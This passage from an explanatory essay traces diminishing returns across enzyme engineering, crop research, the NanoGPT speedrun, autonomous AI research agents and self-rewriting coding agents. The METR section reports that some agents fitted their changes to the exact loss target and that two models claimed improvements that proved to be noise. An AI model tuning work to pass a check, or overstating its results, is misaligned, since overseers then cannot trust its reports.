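In *Complete computational design of high-efficiency Kemp elimination enzymes*, Listov, Vos and colleagues (2025) started further from existing enzymes. Their software combined fragments of natural proteins into thousands of new structures, stabilised them and fitted an active site into each. This produced millions of designs, which the software ranked by predicted stability and activity.

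The team made 73 of them, and three had measurable activity. The best two had efficiencies of 130 and 210. The team redesigned their active sites and tested 18 new versions with five to eight changes each. The best version reached an efficiency of 12,700. It differed from the closest known natural protein by 141 mutations, which would take 141 rounds at Tokuriki's pace of one mutation per round.

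Listov's team then raised the efficiency almost tenfold, to 123,000, by replacing a ring-shaped amino acid in the active site with one that has no ring. Earlier designers had always used a ring-shaped amino acid there to hold the target compound, and the team had initially done the same. This assumption about what the enzyme needed had held back the design, and testing more variants that followed it would not have found the improvement.

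The table compares the new enzyme with the two evolved from HG3, using Patsch's measurements for both of those.

| Enzyme | Method | Efficiency at start | Final efficiency | Maximum reactions per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG3.17 | 17 rounds of directed evolution | 410 | 150,000 | 604 |
| HG3.R5 | Five rounds with a stability filter | 410 | 170,000 | 702 |
| Listov's enzyme | Computer design, then small-scale testing | 130 | 123,000 | 30 |

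Computer design nearly matched the evolved enzymes in efficiency with far fewer laboratory tests, but the evolved enzymes work at least 20 times as fast as the designed ones when the compound is plentiful. Listov and colleagues found no sign of the usual trade-off between stability and activity. In their best design before the final change, the mutations in the active site made the protein both more stable and more active.

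The result may not carry over easily to other reactions, because chemists have studied the Kemp elimination for decades and the software needed a precise model of how the reaction proceeds. It also depended on the starting structures. When the team started from predicted structures of natural proteins instead of new combinations of fragments, the best efficiency was only 2,000, even after they tested 55 designs and several rounds of variants.

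### Machine learning and robots

Other campaigns use machine learning to choose which variants to make. *Active learning-assisted directed evolution* describes a campaign that varied five positions in an enzyme's active site, where the effect of changing one position depended on the others. With 20 possible amino acids at each position, there are 3.2 million combinations. After each round of tests, the researchers updated a model that predicted how well untested variants would work and how uncertain each prediction was. They used both to choose the next batch. As in genomic selection, predictions replaced most of the tests. In three rounds, the yield of the desired product rose from 12% to 93%. Because yield cannot exceed 100%, there was little room for further gains on this measure.

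A model can also propose mutations in pairs, which helps where single mutations do not. *Enhancing prediction accuracy for enzyme activity engineering through sequence co-evolution* used pairs of positions that tended to change together during natural evolution. Its predictions of more active variants were right 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a model based on single positions.

*Protein-confined imidazolium intermediates enable diverse biocatalytic C–C and C–N bond formations* describes a recent campaign without such a model, which tested more than 4,000 variants over three rounds and increased the amount of material converted 2.4-fold. Differences between enzymes and starting points could explain much of the gap between this result and those of the guided campaigns.

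Robots can take over the laboratory work too. *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* reviews a system in which AI agents turn plain-language instructions into laboratory protocols and operate the instruments. In three rounds without human intervention, the system improved an enzyme used to read DNA, and the best variant made 37% fewer sequencing errors than a commercial one. Like PACE, the system removes the manual work between steps, but it can use tests that are not linked to a phage's survival.

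The share of variants that counted as successes rose from about 60% in the first round to 65% in the second and 70% in the third. The review suggests that such systems may reduce diminishing returns. But the success rate can rise without the gains getting larger, because a small improvement counts as much as a large one. Three rounds are also too few to tell whether such systems reduce diminishing returns, because Tokuriki's enzyme improved rapidly for four rounds before its gains fell.

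## Crop yields and the rising cost of research

Tokuriki's team and Lenski's group put about the same effort into every cycle, so diminishing returns appeared as smaller gains. Companies and governments that improve crops can spend more each year, which may keep yields rising even as each gain costs more.

US maize yields have risen steadily for decades. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin (2016) show two straight lines fitted to the national record. From 1866 to 1936, yields stayed near 26 bushels per acre (1.6 tonnes per hectare). From 1937 to 2005, the era of hybrid maize, they rose by about 1.85 bushels per acre each year. On the fitted line, that annual gain equaled 3.7% of the yield in 1954 but 1.3% in 2005.

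### Why yields alone cannot reveal r

The returns to research, r, cannot be estimated from yields alone, because yield records don't measure research effort. Suppose the yields of three crops have all grown by a steady 1.5% a year, while research effort stayed constant for the first, grew by 1.5% a year for the second and grew by 6% a year for the third. If doubling effort doubles the rate of progress (λ = 1), then β, which measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, is 0 for the first crop, 1 for the second and 4 for the third.

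The difference appears only when effort stops growing. By the research equation, a yield that has been growing at a rate *g* then takes this long to double:

$$\text{years to double}=\frac{2^{\beta}-1}{\beta g}$$

| Past growth of effort per year | β | r | Years to double if effort grows as before | Years to double if effort stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | infinite | 46 | 46 |
| 1.5% | 1 | 1 | 46 | 67 |
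| 6% | 4 | 0.25 | 46 | 250 |

### Research effort behind four crops

Bloom and colleagues compared yields with research effort for maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat in the United States. They used average yields on real farms and smoothed out fluctuations, which come mostly from the weather. Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5% a year.

They measured effort by dividing total public and private research spending on each crop by the average income of university-educated men, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Their narrow estimate covers breeding and genetic modification, and their broad one adds research on crop protection, such as herbicides and pesticides.

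They then divided the growth rate of yields over the next five years by the number of researchers, and called the result research productivity. The table gives the changes they found between 1969 and 2009. They did not calculate r, but they assume that λ is 1, so r is 1/β for each of their estimates of β.

| Crop | Rise in effort, narrow | Fall in research productivity, narrow | r, narrow | Rise in effort, broad | Fall in research productivity, broad | r, broad |
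|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 23.0-fold | 52.2-fold | 0.14 | 5.3-fold | 12.0-fold | 0.22 |
| Soybeans | 23.4-fold | 18.7-fold | 0.16 | 7.3-fold | 5.8-fold | 0.26 |
| Cotton | 10.6-fold | 3.8-fold | 0.40 | 1.7-fold | none (1.7-fold rise) | no meaningful value |
| Wheat | 6.1-fold | 11.7-fold | 0.15 | 2.0-fold | 3.8-fold | 0.27 |

Maize and soybeans fit the pattern of rising effort best. The economist Matt Clancy points out that research on cotton and wheat stayed roughly constant for long periods. Cotton research became more productive on the broad measure.

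### From effort to r

If yields double at a steady rate while effort rises 20-fold, effort doubles about 4.3 times for one doubling of yields. β/λ is then about 4.3, and r is 1/4.3, or about 0.23.

Maize yields did not grow at a steady rate, so the calculation for maize needs another step. Research productivity fell 52.2-fold while effort rose only 23-fold, so the growth rate of yields fell by a factor of 2.3. In the research equation with λ = 1, each 1% rise in yields lowers research productivity by β%. Maize yields rose about 1.38% a year, while research productivity fell 9.9% a year on the narrow measure and 6.2% on the broad one. Dividing each rate of decline by the growth rate of yields gives a β of 7.2 or 4.5, and hence an r of 0.14 or 0.22. Doubling maize yields would require about 150 times as much effort on the narrow measure and 23 times as much on the broad one.

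Dividing the growth of yields by the growth of effort would give higher values, 0.18 and 0.33, because that method assumes steady growth. The choice of λ matters much less. When Bloom and colleagues set λ to 0.75 to allow for duplicated work, research productivity fell more slowly, but r (now 0.75/β) barely changed, at 0.13 and 0.20.

A large fall in research productivity does not by itself imply a low r. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, about the same as for soybeans on the narrow measure. But the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, more than 20 doublings in all, while research effort doubled only about four times. That gives an r of about 5, roughly 30 times the value for soybeans.

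### How much of the gain is genetic

Farm yields also depend on fertiliser, planting density and weather, so breeding explains only part of the gain. To isolate its share, researchers such as Donald Duvick grew old and new maize hybrids under the same conditions. According to Tollenaar and Lee, genetics accounted for 40% to 60% of the yield improvement in trials with varieties and hybrids from the 1920s to the 1980s. If breeding produced half the gain throughout 1969–2009, r for seed research would fall from 0.14 to about 0.07.

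Rizzo, Monzon and colleagues (2022) point out in *Climate and agronomy, not genetics, underpin recent maize yield gains* that side-by-side trials of old and new hybrids can exaggerate genetic progress, because breeders selected the new hybrids under recent climate, soils and farming methods, and the old ones under conditions that no longer exist. In two of the trials they review, the gain was much smaller or absent among hybrids from the last 20 years.

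Rizzo and colleagues analyzed farmers' records from about 3,000 irrigated maize fields a year in Nebraska between 2005 and 2018. They used a crop model to estimate how much yields would have risen from changes in weather and carbon dioxide alone. They then estimated the effects of changes in farming practice and attributed the remaining increase to genetics.

| Source of gain | Gain per year (kg per hectare) | Share of total |
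|---|---|---|
| Climate | 89 | 48% |
| Farming practice | 73 | 39% |
| Genetics | 24 | 13% |

Most of the climate gain came from cooler weather, which gave the kernels longer to fill. The gain from farming practice came mainly from extra nitrogen fertiliser and denser planting. Yield per hectare can therefore rise without any new idea if farmers use more of an input.

The 13% attributed to genetics is probably too low for US maize as a whole. These fields already produced 84% of the modeled maximum yield, so they had less room to improve than most farms. The division between genetics and farming practice is also partly arbitrary. Denser planting might have raised yields less without modern hybrids, which tolerate crowding better, but the calculation credits the gain from denser planting to farming practice. The genetics share is what remains after subtracting the other two estimates, so it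 also includes any errors in them.

Other researchers dispute such low estimates. In trials by Messina and colleagues, also published in 2022 and described by Science Societies, drought-tolerant hybrids outyielded a comparison group both with ample water and under drought. Messina's team argues that some recent studies did not properly account for hybrids' contribution. However, comparing particular hybrids under controlled conditions cannot show what share of the gain on ordinary farms came from breeding.

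### Research that keeps yields from falling

Some research only maintains existing yields. Pests and diseases evolve to overcome a crop's resistance, so breeders must keep replacing varieties whose yields would otherwise fall each year. *Harvesting Prosperity* reports that this maintenance research may make up around 40% of all agricultural research in advanced farming systems. Because it prevents losses, its benefit does not appear as a rise in yields.

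Maintenance therefore makes the return on each dollar look worse, but it affects r only if its share of research changes. If the share stays at 40%, research aimed at new gains grows as fast as total research, and under steady growth r is unaffected. If the share rises, r is underestimated. For example, if maintenance had doubled from 20% to 40% of broad maize research between 1969 and 2009, effort aimed at new gains would have risen 4.0-fold instead of 5.3-fold, and r would be 0.25 instead of 0.22. Even a large shift towards maintenance would explain little of the low r for maize.

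Estimates that count all agricultural research have a related problem, because much of that research has other aims, such as food safety or the environment. The National Research Council's *The Global Landscape of Agricultural Research and Development* (2014) reports that the share of state experiment station research aimed at maintaining or raising farm productivity fell from 69% in 1985 to 56% in 2009. Bloom and colleagues largely avoid this problem for individual crops by counting only research on breeding and crop protection.

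### Disputes over the measure

In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, Alston and Pardey (2022) give the most detailed criticism based on agriculture. They accept that productivity growth per unit of research has fallen but deny that this shows researchers have become less productive. Bloom and colleagues treat the effect of research as almost immediate and permanent, but new crop varieties take years to develop and more years to spread, and they eventually become obsolete. Standard models of farm research distribute the effect of each year's spending over 35 to 50 years.

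Alston and Pardey therefore prefer to measure a stock of useful knowledge, *K*, which is a weighted sum of past research spending. Productivity then depends on the stock:

$$\text{productivity}=c\,K^{b}$$

Here *c* and *b* are constants. If spending stays constant, eventually new knowledge only replaces what becomes obsolete. *K* then stops growing, and so does productivity, even though researchers still add as much knowledge per dollar as before.

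This changes the interpretation of falling returns more than it changes *r*. When spending and productivity both grow steadily, *K* grows as fast as spending, so *b* plays the same role as *r*. In Alston and Pardey's figures, the stock of wheat research rose from about $22 million in 1970 to $106 million in 2017, or 3.4% a year, while yields grew by about 1% a year. That gives a rough estimate of 0.3 for *r*, close to the 0.27 from Bloom's broad measure.

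Alston and Pardey also counted new wheat varieties, which are a more direct product of breeding than yields. Farmers adopted 20 to 30 new varieties a year between 1985 and 2004 and about 70 a year by the mid-2010s, while the number of wheat breeders stayed near 200. Breeders became more productive by this count, but it doesn't measure how much each variety improves on the last. Wheat yields kept rising linearly, so their percentage growth slowed. Some of the new varieties probably suited local conditions better or replaced ones that pests had overcome, which would help explain why yield growth didn't speed up as the number of varieties rose.

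Another objection is to measuring ideas as percentage improvements. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that they define an idea as a fixed percentage improvement for convenience, and that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title for their paper. Alston and Pardey write that they would object much less to a paper that claimed only that exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

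An OECD essay reports that US agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while maize yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year. The absolute gains did not shrink, but annual percentage growth slowed from 1.5% to 1.0%. In the research equation, constant effort and linear growth imply a β of 1, so r equals λ and could be as high as 1. Measuring effort by total agricultural research instead of maize research can therefore raise r several-fold for the same crop. But the total is a poor measure of effort on maize, because it can stay flat while seed companies spend far more on that crop.

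Bloom and colleagues also consider errors in their effort data. Useful discoveries from other fields would raise measured research productivity, so these discoveries cannot easily explain a fall unless their contribution has declined. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that undercounting research in the early years would exaggerate the fall. They add that companies may have shifted towards research that protects their market position, which could lower returns even if ideas were not becoming scarcer.

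A newer challenge comes from Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), who find in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that US companies now obtain more patents per unit of research than they used to, but that their growth has slowed after allowing for patents. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* applies this argument to crops. Breeders could be producing better seed as efficiently as ever, but if farmers are slow to buy it, yields would understate what the research achieved. Slow adoption is unlikely to explain the small genetic gain in Nebraska, where farmers replaced their hybrids about every three years, according to Rizzo and colleagues.

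## AI agents tuning the training of small language models

Crop yields reflect weather and fertiliser as well as research. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in AI research, avoids that problem by giving everyone the same task and hardware. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance in the least time on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. Jordan's *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024) gives the rules and early records.

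Performance here means the model's loss on web text it has not seen. The model predicts each token (a word or part of one) from the text before it, and the loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The target of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 27.

Contestants may change almost anything except the text, but they must show at the 1% significance level that their code reaches the target. Each new record becomes the code that others try to beat, so the contest is an improvement loop in which, until recently, people supplied all the variants.

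### From 45 minutes to seven seconds

The first record was 45 minutes, set in May 2024 when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The table combines Jordan's list with the later one in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026). The table's last column shows the constant percentage cut that would produce the same total.

| Stretch | New records | Time at start | Time at end | Cut per record |
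|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 20 | 45 minutes | 176 seconds | 12.8% |
| To early 2026 | 45 | 180.8 seconds | 95.7 seconds | 1.4% |
| Later in 2026 | 25 | 95.7 seconds | 67.6 seconds | 1.4% |
| Next record | 1 | 67.6 seconds | 39.9 seconds | 40.9% |
| October 2026 | 1 | 39.9 seconds | 6.7 seconds | 83.2% |

(The second stretch starts higher because changes to the timing rules and software added about five seconds.)

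The training time halved almost four times in the first eight months. Over the next 14 months, up to the 78th record in March 2026 (85.56 seconds), it halved only about once more. Contestants set records more often in those 14 months, about four a month compared with two and a half in the first eight, but each record gained only about a tenth as much.

In April 2026, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Imported ideas came straight from a paper or software library, adapted ones significantly changed existing work, and invented ones began in the speedrun. Imported ideas multiplied training speed 6.7-fold, adapted ones 3.0-fold and invented ones 1.6-fold, for a total speed-up of about 31-fold. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

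Early progress was fast largely because the first contestants could draw on ideas that other researchers had already developed, much as the Illinois breeders drew on the variation in Burr's White. Later contestants had to develop more ideas of their own, as Lenski's bacteria had to rely on new mutations from the start.

METR also graded each idea by depth, from shallow to breakthrough. Shallow and moderate ideas produced about 21-fold of the 31-fold speed-up. One of them was just a switch to a newly released software tool, which cut the training time by 30%. METR's example of a breakthrough is Muon, a new optimiser (the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights), which cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes.

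Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a human. By Brunborg's figures, these records cut the time by 1.2%, 0.9%, 0.5% and 1.3%, slightly less than the average for that period. METR rated none of them as deep, but few recent human records were deep either. One agent noticed that the software had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. The list of records does not show how much people guided these agents or how many attempts failed.

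The October 2026 entry differed from most earlier ones by giving the model hints about the next token. Language models learn little from a passage they see only once or twice, so Brunborg used the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The early-2025 record, by comparison, trained on only 0.73 billion tokens. The model receives the most common continuations from the table and learns how much weight to give them. On some rare passages, such as lines from *Moby-Dick*, the loss fell from between 3.4 and 4.6 to below 0.2, although most of the overall gain came from ordinary phrases.

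This entry succeeded by using a resource its competitors had not used, like the bacteria that began to eat citrate. It also changed what the contest measures, because part of the prediction now comes from looking text up.

### The cost of another 1%

Records include only the ideas that worked, so they reveal little about effort. In July 2026, METR estimated the effort from two sources. Two leading contestants recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that gained 9.8% in total, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from its code and discussion, then scaled those estimates up because they were lower than the contestants' own. The scaled estimates came to about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, each further 1% cost very roughly $2,500.

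Before about the 19th record, the same gain had cost around $200. The cost rose about twelvefold as imported ideas ran out, then stayed roughly flat while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. A constant cost per percentage gain means that β in the research equation is close to zero, compared with estimates of 4.5 and 7.2 for maize.

METR doubts that β would stay near zero over a wider range, and the data cover only one doubling of speed. Between the 19th record and April 2026, cumulative effort rose about fivefold while speed rose only 2.3-fold. If both had been growing steadily, r would be about 0.5, far below the very high value that a β near zero implies.

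The hours are also uncertain. For one record, the contestant reported 40 hours and the language model estimated seven. These estimates also leave out the work of outside researchers whose papers inspired some records. The contestants said that better tools and intuition had offset the growing scarcity of ideas. They spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One told METR that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute, and each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing.

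The $2,500 figure is the cost of continuing a familiar kind of search. Brunborg's improvement equals about 178 successive cuts of 1%, which would cost about $440,000 at that rate. METR estimates that all human work on the speedrun up to April 2026 cost $250,000.

### The expenditure horizon

METR used its cost estimate to compare agents with people. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which agent and human would achieve the same improvement. Suppose an agent finds a 1% speed-up for its first $1,000 and nothing after that. A human would need $2,500 for the same gain. The agent is the better choice for budgets between $1,000 and $2,500, and the human is above that, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $2,500.

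METR started six agents from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to about $10,000 over five days, including the cost of 32 GPUs. METR then re-ran every claimed improvement at least 40 times. The improvements claimed by two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were only noise, so their horizon was zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster, which is similar to the gain from a typical human record.

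The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work.

| Assumed human cost of 1% | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The agents' set-up was probably inefficient too, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of most runs' costs. METR thinks cheaper experiments would not change the horizon much, because the agents' progress had flattened. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them combinations of the same few settings. The speedrun's maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". He would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the other changes worked only because the agents had fitted them to the exact loss target.

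Other features of the test could bias the result in either direction. The starting code already contained improvements by agents, which left fewer easy ones to find, but the companies that built the models may have trained them on this task. The test also covers only agents working alone, and people assisted by agents might do better than either agents or people alone. If agents eventually beat people at every budget, the two curves will no longer cross and the horizon will not exist.

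### Newer models and longer runs

The Decoder points out that METR's test left out three newer models (Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol). All three appear in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, an August 2026 study of 153 runs with 18 models by the AI company Prime Intellect. The study used a version of the speedrun that counts training steps, each of which is one update of the model's weights, instead of seconds. Agents could change the optimiser and related settings but had no internet access. They started from code that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry needed 2,600.

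| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Length of best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days |

In the first 24 hours, Fable 5 saved 280 steps, two and a half times as many as Opus 4.8. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, so Fable 5's gap with Opus 5 could be chance, but its gap with Opus 4.8 is probably too large for that. METR's cost estimate applies to seconds, not steps, so these results do not establish an expenditure horizon for the newer models. They suggest, however, that METR's figures were out of date within weeks.

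Fable 5's run also shows that a long loop can keep improving. After the first day it saved another 284 steps over 7.7 days, or about 37 a day. Its daily gain had fallen more than sevenfold, but the run had not reached a plateau. When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 began to test pairs of changes that made training worse separately but better together. Tokuriki's enzyme screen would have missed such pairs. The stronger models also repeated borderline tests and returned to rejected ideas after other parts of the code had changed, while weaker ones often dropped a whole family of ideas after one bad run.

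None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes the same weakness in an earlier two-week experiment. Agents using GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 carried out about 10,000 training runs and reached 2,930 steps, ahead of the human result of 2,990, but they relied on new human entries to keep improving. In one phase, Prime Intellect accepted only ideas that passed a novelty check, and the agents failed to improve on the baseline. They were good at combining and adjusting known methods, which resembles DNA shuffling more than new mutation.

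### Autoresearch and the five-minute test

In March 2026, Karpathy released a much simpler loop called autoresearch. An AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on one GPU and measures its loss. The agent keeps the edit if the loss improved and restores the old code if it didn't, then tries another edit.

Karpathy's agent ran about 700 trials and kept about 20 changes. At five minutes each, 700 trials take 58 hours, so the agent found a useful change about once every three hours. Fortune (2026) reports that the same 20 changes made a larger but still fairly small model train 11% faster. Its training time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, an average gain of about 0.6% per change.

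The gain depends on how well people have already tuned the code. Tobias Lütke, the head of the software company Shopify, ran autoresearch overnight on a model for internal company data and reported a 19% improvement after only 37 experiments. The two percentages measure different things, but less-tuned code would leave more easy improvements to find.

A five-minute run can detect changes that make each step faster or help the model learn more in its first few thousand steps, but not benefits that appear only after hours of training. It may also favour changes that help only in short runs. Small gains are hard to detect because two runs of identical code end with slightly different losses.

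If a change improves the loss by half the standard deviation of that random variation, an agent that compares one run of the new code with one run of the old will wrongly reject the change 36% of the time. A change with no effect will pass half the time. For the true gain to equal two standard errors, the agent needs 32 runs of each version, and the runs of the new version alone would take 2 hours 40 minutes. Dairy breeders faced the same choice between a quick test and an accurate one. The quick test works well while large gains remain but becomes less reliable as the gains shrink towards the size of the noise.

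A search may also stall because of the searcher's limits rather than the task's. Dozens of people with hundreds of agents had brought the loss in Karpathy's set-up down to 0.9372 bits per byte of text. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that the company's system reached 0.9109. The best community version needed about 1.3 times as much training time as Recursive's to match Karpathy's original overnight result. The improvement came from many changes together, including a better way for the model to retain information about the last few tokens.

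### Predicting which change will work

An agent would waste fewer runs if it could predict which ideas would fail. Ji and Ding (2026) studied this in *Rehearse*, using the public logs of AutoSOTA, a system in which an agent tries to improve the code behind published machine-learning papers. In the first two rounds, 70% of the agent's changes helped, by 3.6% on average. From the sixth round on, 43% helped, by 0.3% on average. If failed changes count as zero, the average gain per trial was about a twentieth of what it had been in the first two rounds.

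Ji and Ding then tested directly whether language models could predict which changes would work. They took 366 pairs of proposed changes from 39 tasks, hid the results and asked the models which change in each pair had worked or worked better. They asked about each pair twice, with the order reversed, and counted only consistent answers. When few earlier changes had succeeded, the models were right 82.8% of the time. Once at least three had succeeded, accuracy fell to 56.9%, barely better than guessing, yet the models answered consistently in 85% of cases, up from 76%.

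Showing the models a few similar past attempts and their results raised their accuracy on late decisions to 83.5%, while showing them the full history raised it only to 70.8%. Most late outcomes were therefore still predictable, although late decisions may be harder because the obvious improvements are gone. The models seem to have lacked relevant evidence about code that had changed since the start, much as genomic predictions lose accuracy when breeders do not update them with records from recent generations.

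Ji and Ding built this into a method called Rehearse. The agent proposes five changes, compares them using similar past results and runs only the most promising. They tested it in 4,000 training runs on three tasks, with 100 runs per search and five searches for each method.

| Task | Improvement with the ordinary loop | Improvement with Rehearse |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model loss | 7.1% | 10.7% |
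| Image-classification accuracy | 2.10% | 2.85% |
| Forecasting error | 40.1% | 54.0% |

On the language task, they also tested the parts of the method separately. Proposing several ideas and running the first gave 6.9%, no better than the ordinary loop. Choosing among the ideas without the memory gave 8.4%, and the full method, which adds the memory, gave 10.7%. More variants therefore helped only when the agent could tell good ones from bad, as expected from the accuracy term in the breeder's equation.

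On the image and forecasting tasks, Rehearse matched the ordinary loop's final result after 54 and 63 runs, respectively, instead of 100. The saving in total computing is somewhat smaller, because these counts leave out the computing needed to propose and compare ideas. Each choice among five candidates takes 20 calls to a language model. Those calls are well worth making when a training run takes 30 minutes, as it did on the language task, but less so when a run takes seconds.

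### From small models to large ones

The cycles can be fast because the models are small. The speedrun's model has 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while the largest models have hundreds of billions or more. The value of these loops for AI development depends on whether their discoveries also work in larger models.

Some improvements found on small models also work on larger ones. METR reports that the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, adopted the Muon optimizer. Jordan applied the speedrun code of October 2024 to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which then matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common-sense reasoning for $233 of computing instead of $576. The cost fell by a factor of 2.5, while the speed-up on the small model at that time was about 3.5-fold. Much of the gain therefore remained in a model twelve times larger, though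 the two figures measure slightly different things.

Jordan also expects some speedrun methods to fail in larger models, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network. Brunborg's hints might help a large model less, since it would already have learned many of the phrases in the table. There was a similar doubt about whether the gains in Weber's flies would carry over, because the flies improved more in the wind tunnel than in still air.

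Tests on small models can also miss valuable ideas. METR cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the biggest efficiency gains came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. An agent that tests such an idea on a small model may see little benefit and discard it. Testing it on a larger model takes longer and costs more. METR notes that developers of the most advanced models may not know whether a change has worked until they have spent millions of dollars on compute.

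## Self-rewriting agents and reinforcement learning

The agents in the speedrun edited another model's training code, so their discoveries did not make them better researchers. Two other loops change the system that does the work. Some coding agents rewrite their own program, and reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights according to how well its answers score. Both need variation, as breeding does, but they get it from different sources.

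### An agent that edits its own code

A coding agent consists of a language model and a program that gives the model its instructions, tools and workflow. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had an agent rewrite this program while the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed fixed. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin version tests each change instead.

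The search starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The parent analyses the logs from its own tests, proposes a new feature and adds that feature to its code to create a new agent. The system tests the new agent on ten coding problems, then on more if it does well. The new agent enters the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

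Over 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On 50 problems from Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The gain on the full Polyglot benchmark was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Picking the best of many agents on only 50 problems favours agents that got lucky, so the full-benchmark result is more reliable.

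The useful changes included a tool for editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and a routine that makes several attempts at a problem and picks the best. The changes also helped with models that were not used in the search. Replacing the original agent with the evolved one raised the share of SWE-bench problems solved from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 23.0% to 33.0% with OpenAI's o3-mini.

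Zhang and colleagues also ran the search without self-modification, so the original agent wrote every change no matter how good its descendants became. Scores rose in the early iterations, but the gains soon tapered off. The search in which the improver itself improved did better on both benchmarks, but the comparison does not show that its gains accelerated.

Removing the archive also made results worse, because each change then had to build on the latest working version, and one bad change made later progress harder. With the archive, two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents. A search that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded both. Tokuriki's team similarly found that their enzyme improved again after they kept many weaker variants.

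The archive preserves variation, but the language model creates it by proposing each new feature. The model never changes, so its ability limits what the search can find. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks, roughly four hours per new agent, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agents would keep improving in a longer run.

Later systems changed how the search chooses parents and what an agent may edit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure for a whole clade (an agent and its descendants). An individual's own record may be a poor guide to the value of its offspring, which is also why dairy breeders use progeny tests. Another successor, Live-SWE-Agent, rewrites its tools while it works on a problem, which makes the cycle much shorter.

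The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its own rules for keeping agents and choosing parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents makes the modification procedure editable and has improved performance in several domains.

An agent's scores can rise without the agent becoming better at making improvements. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, point out that a system can produce successively better agents with a fixed update strategy, and that a gain in one iteration does not guarantee a gain in the next. A stricter test would give an early and a late version of the agent the same starting code, model and budget, then compare how much each improved the code.

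### Reinforcement learning and the loss of variety

In reinforcement learning, a model answers the same question several times, a checker scores the answers, and an update to the weights makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Each update completes one cycle of the loop. The variants are the model's own answers, so if the model always gives the same answer, there is nothing to select between.

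Researchers measure this variety by entropy. At each point in an answer, the model gives every possible next token a probability *p*, and the entropy *H* is the average of −ln *p*, weighted by *p*. The figures below average this over whole answers and many questions. If two tokens each had a probability of 1/2 at every point, *H* would be ln 2, or about 0.69, and $e^H$ would be 2. So $e^H$ is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing among at each point.

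Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 updates used up 73% of the entropy and produced 76% of the gain in performance. After 800 updates, the figures were 94% and 93%. The two shares were nearly equal at both points, much as under Robertson's limit, where the share of the total response achieved always equals the share of genetic variance lost.

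Performance *R* followed a curve with two fitted constants, *a* and *b*:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

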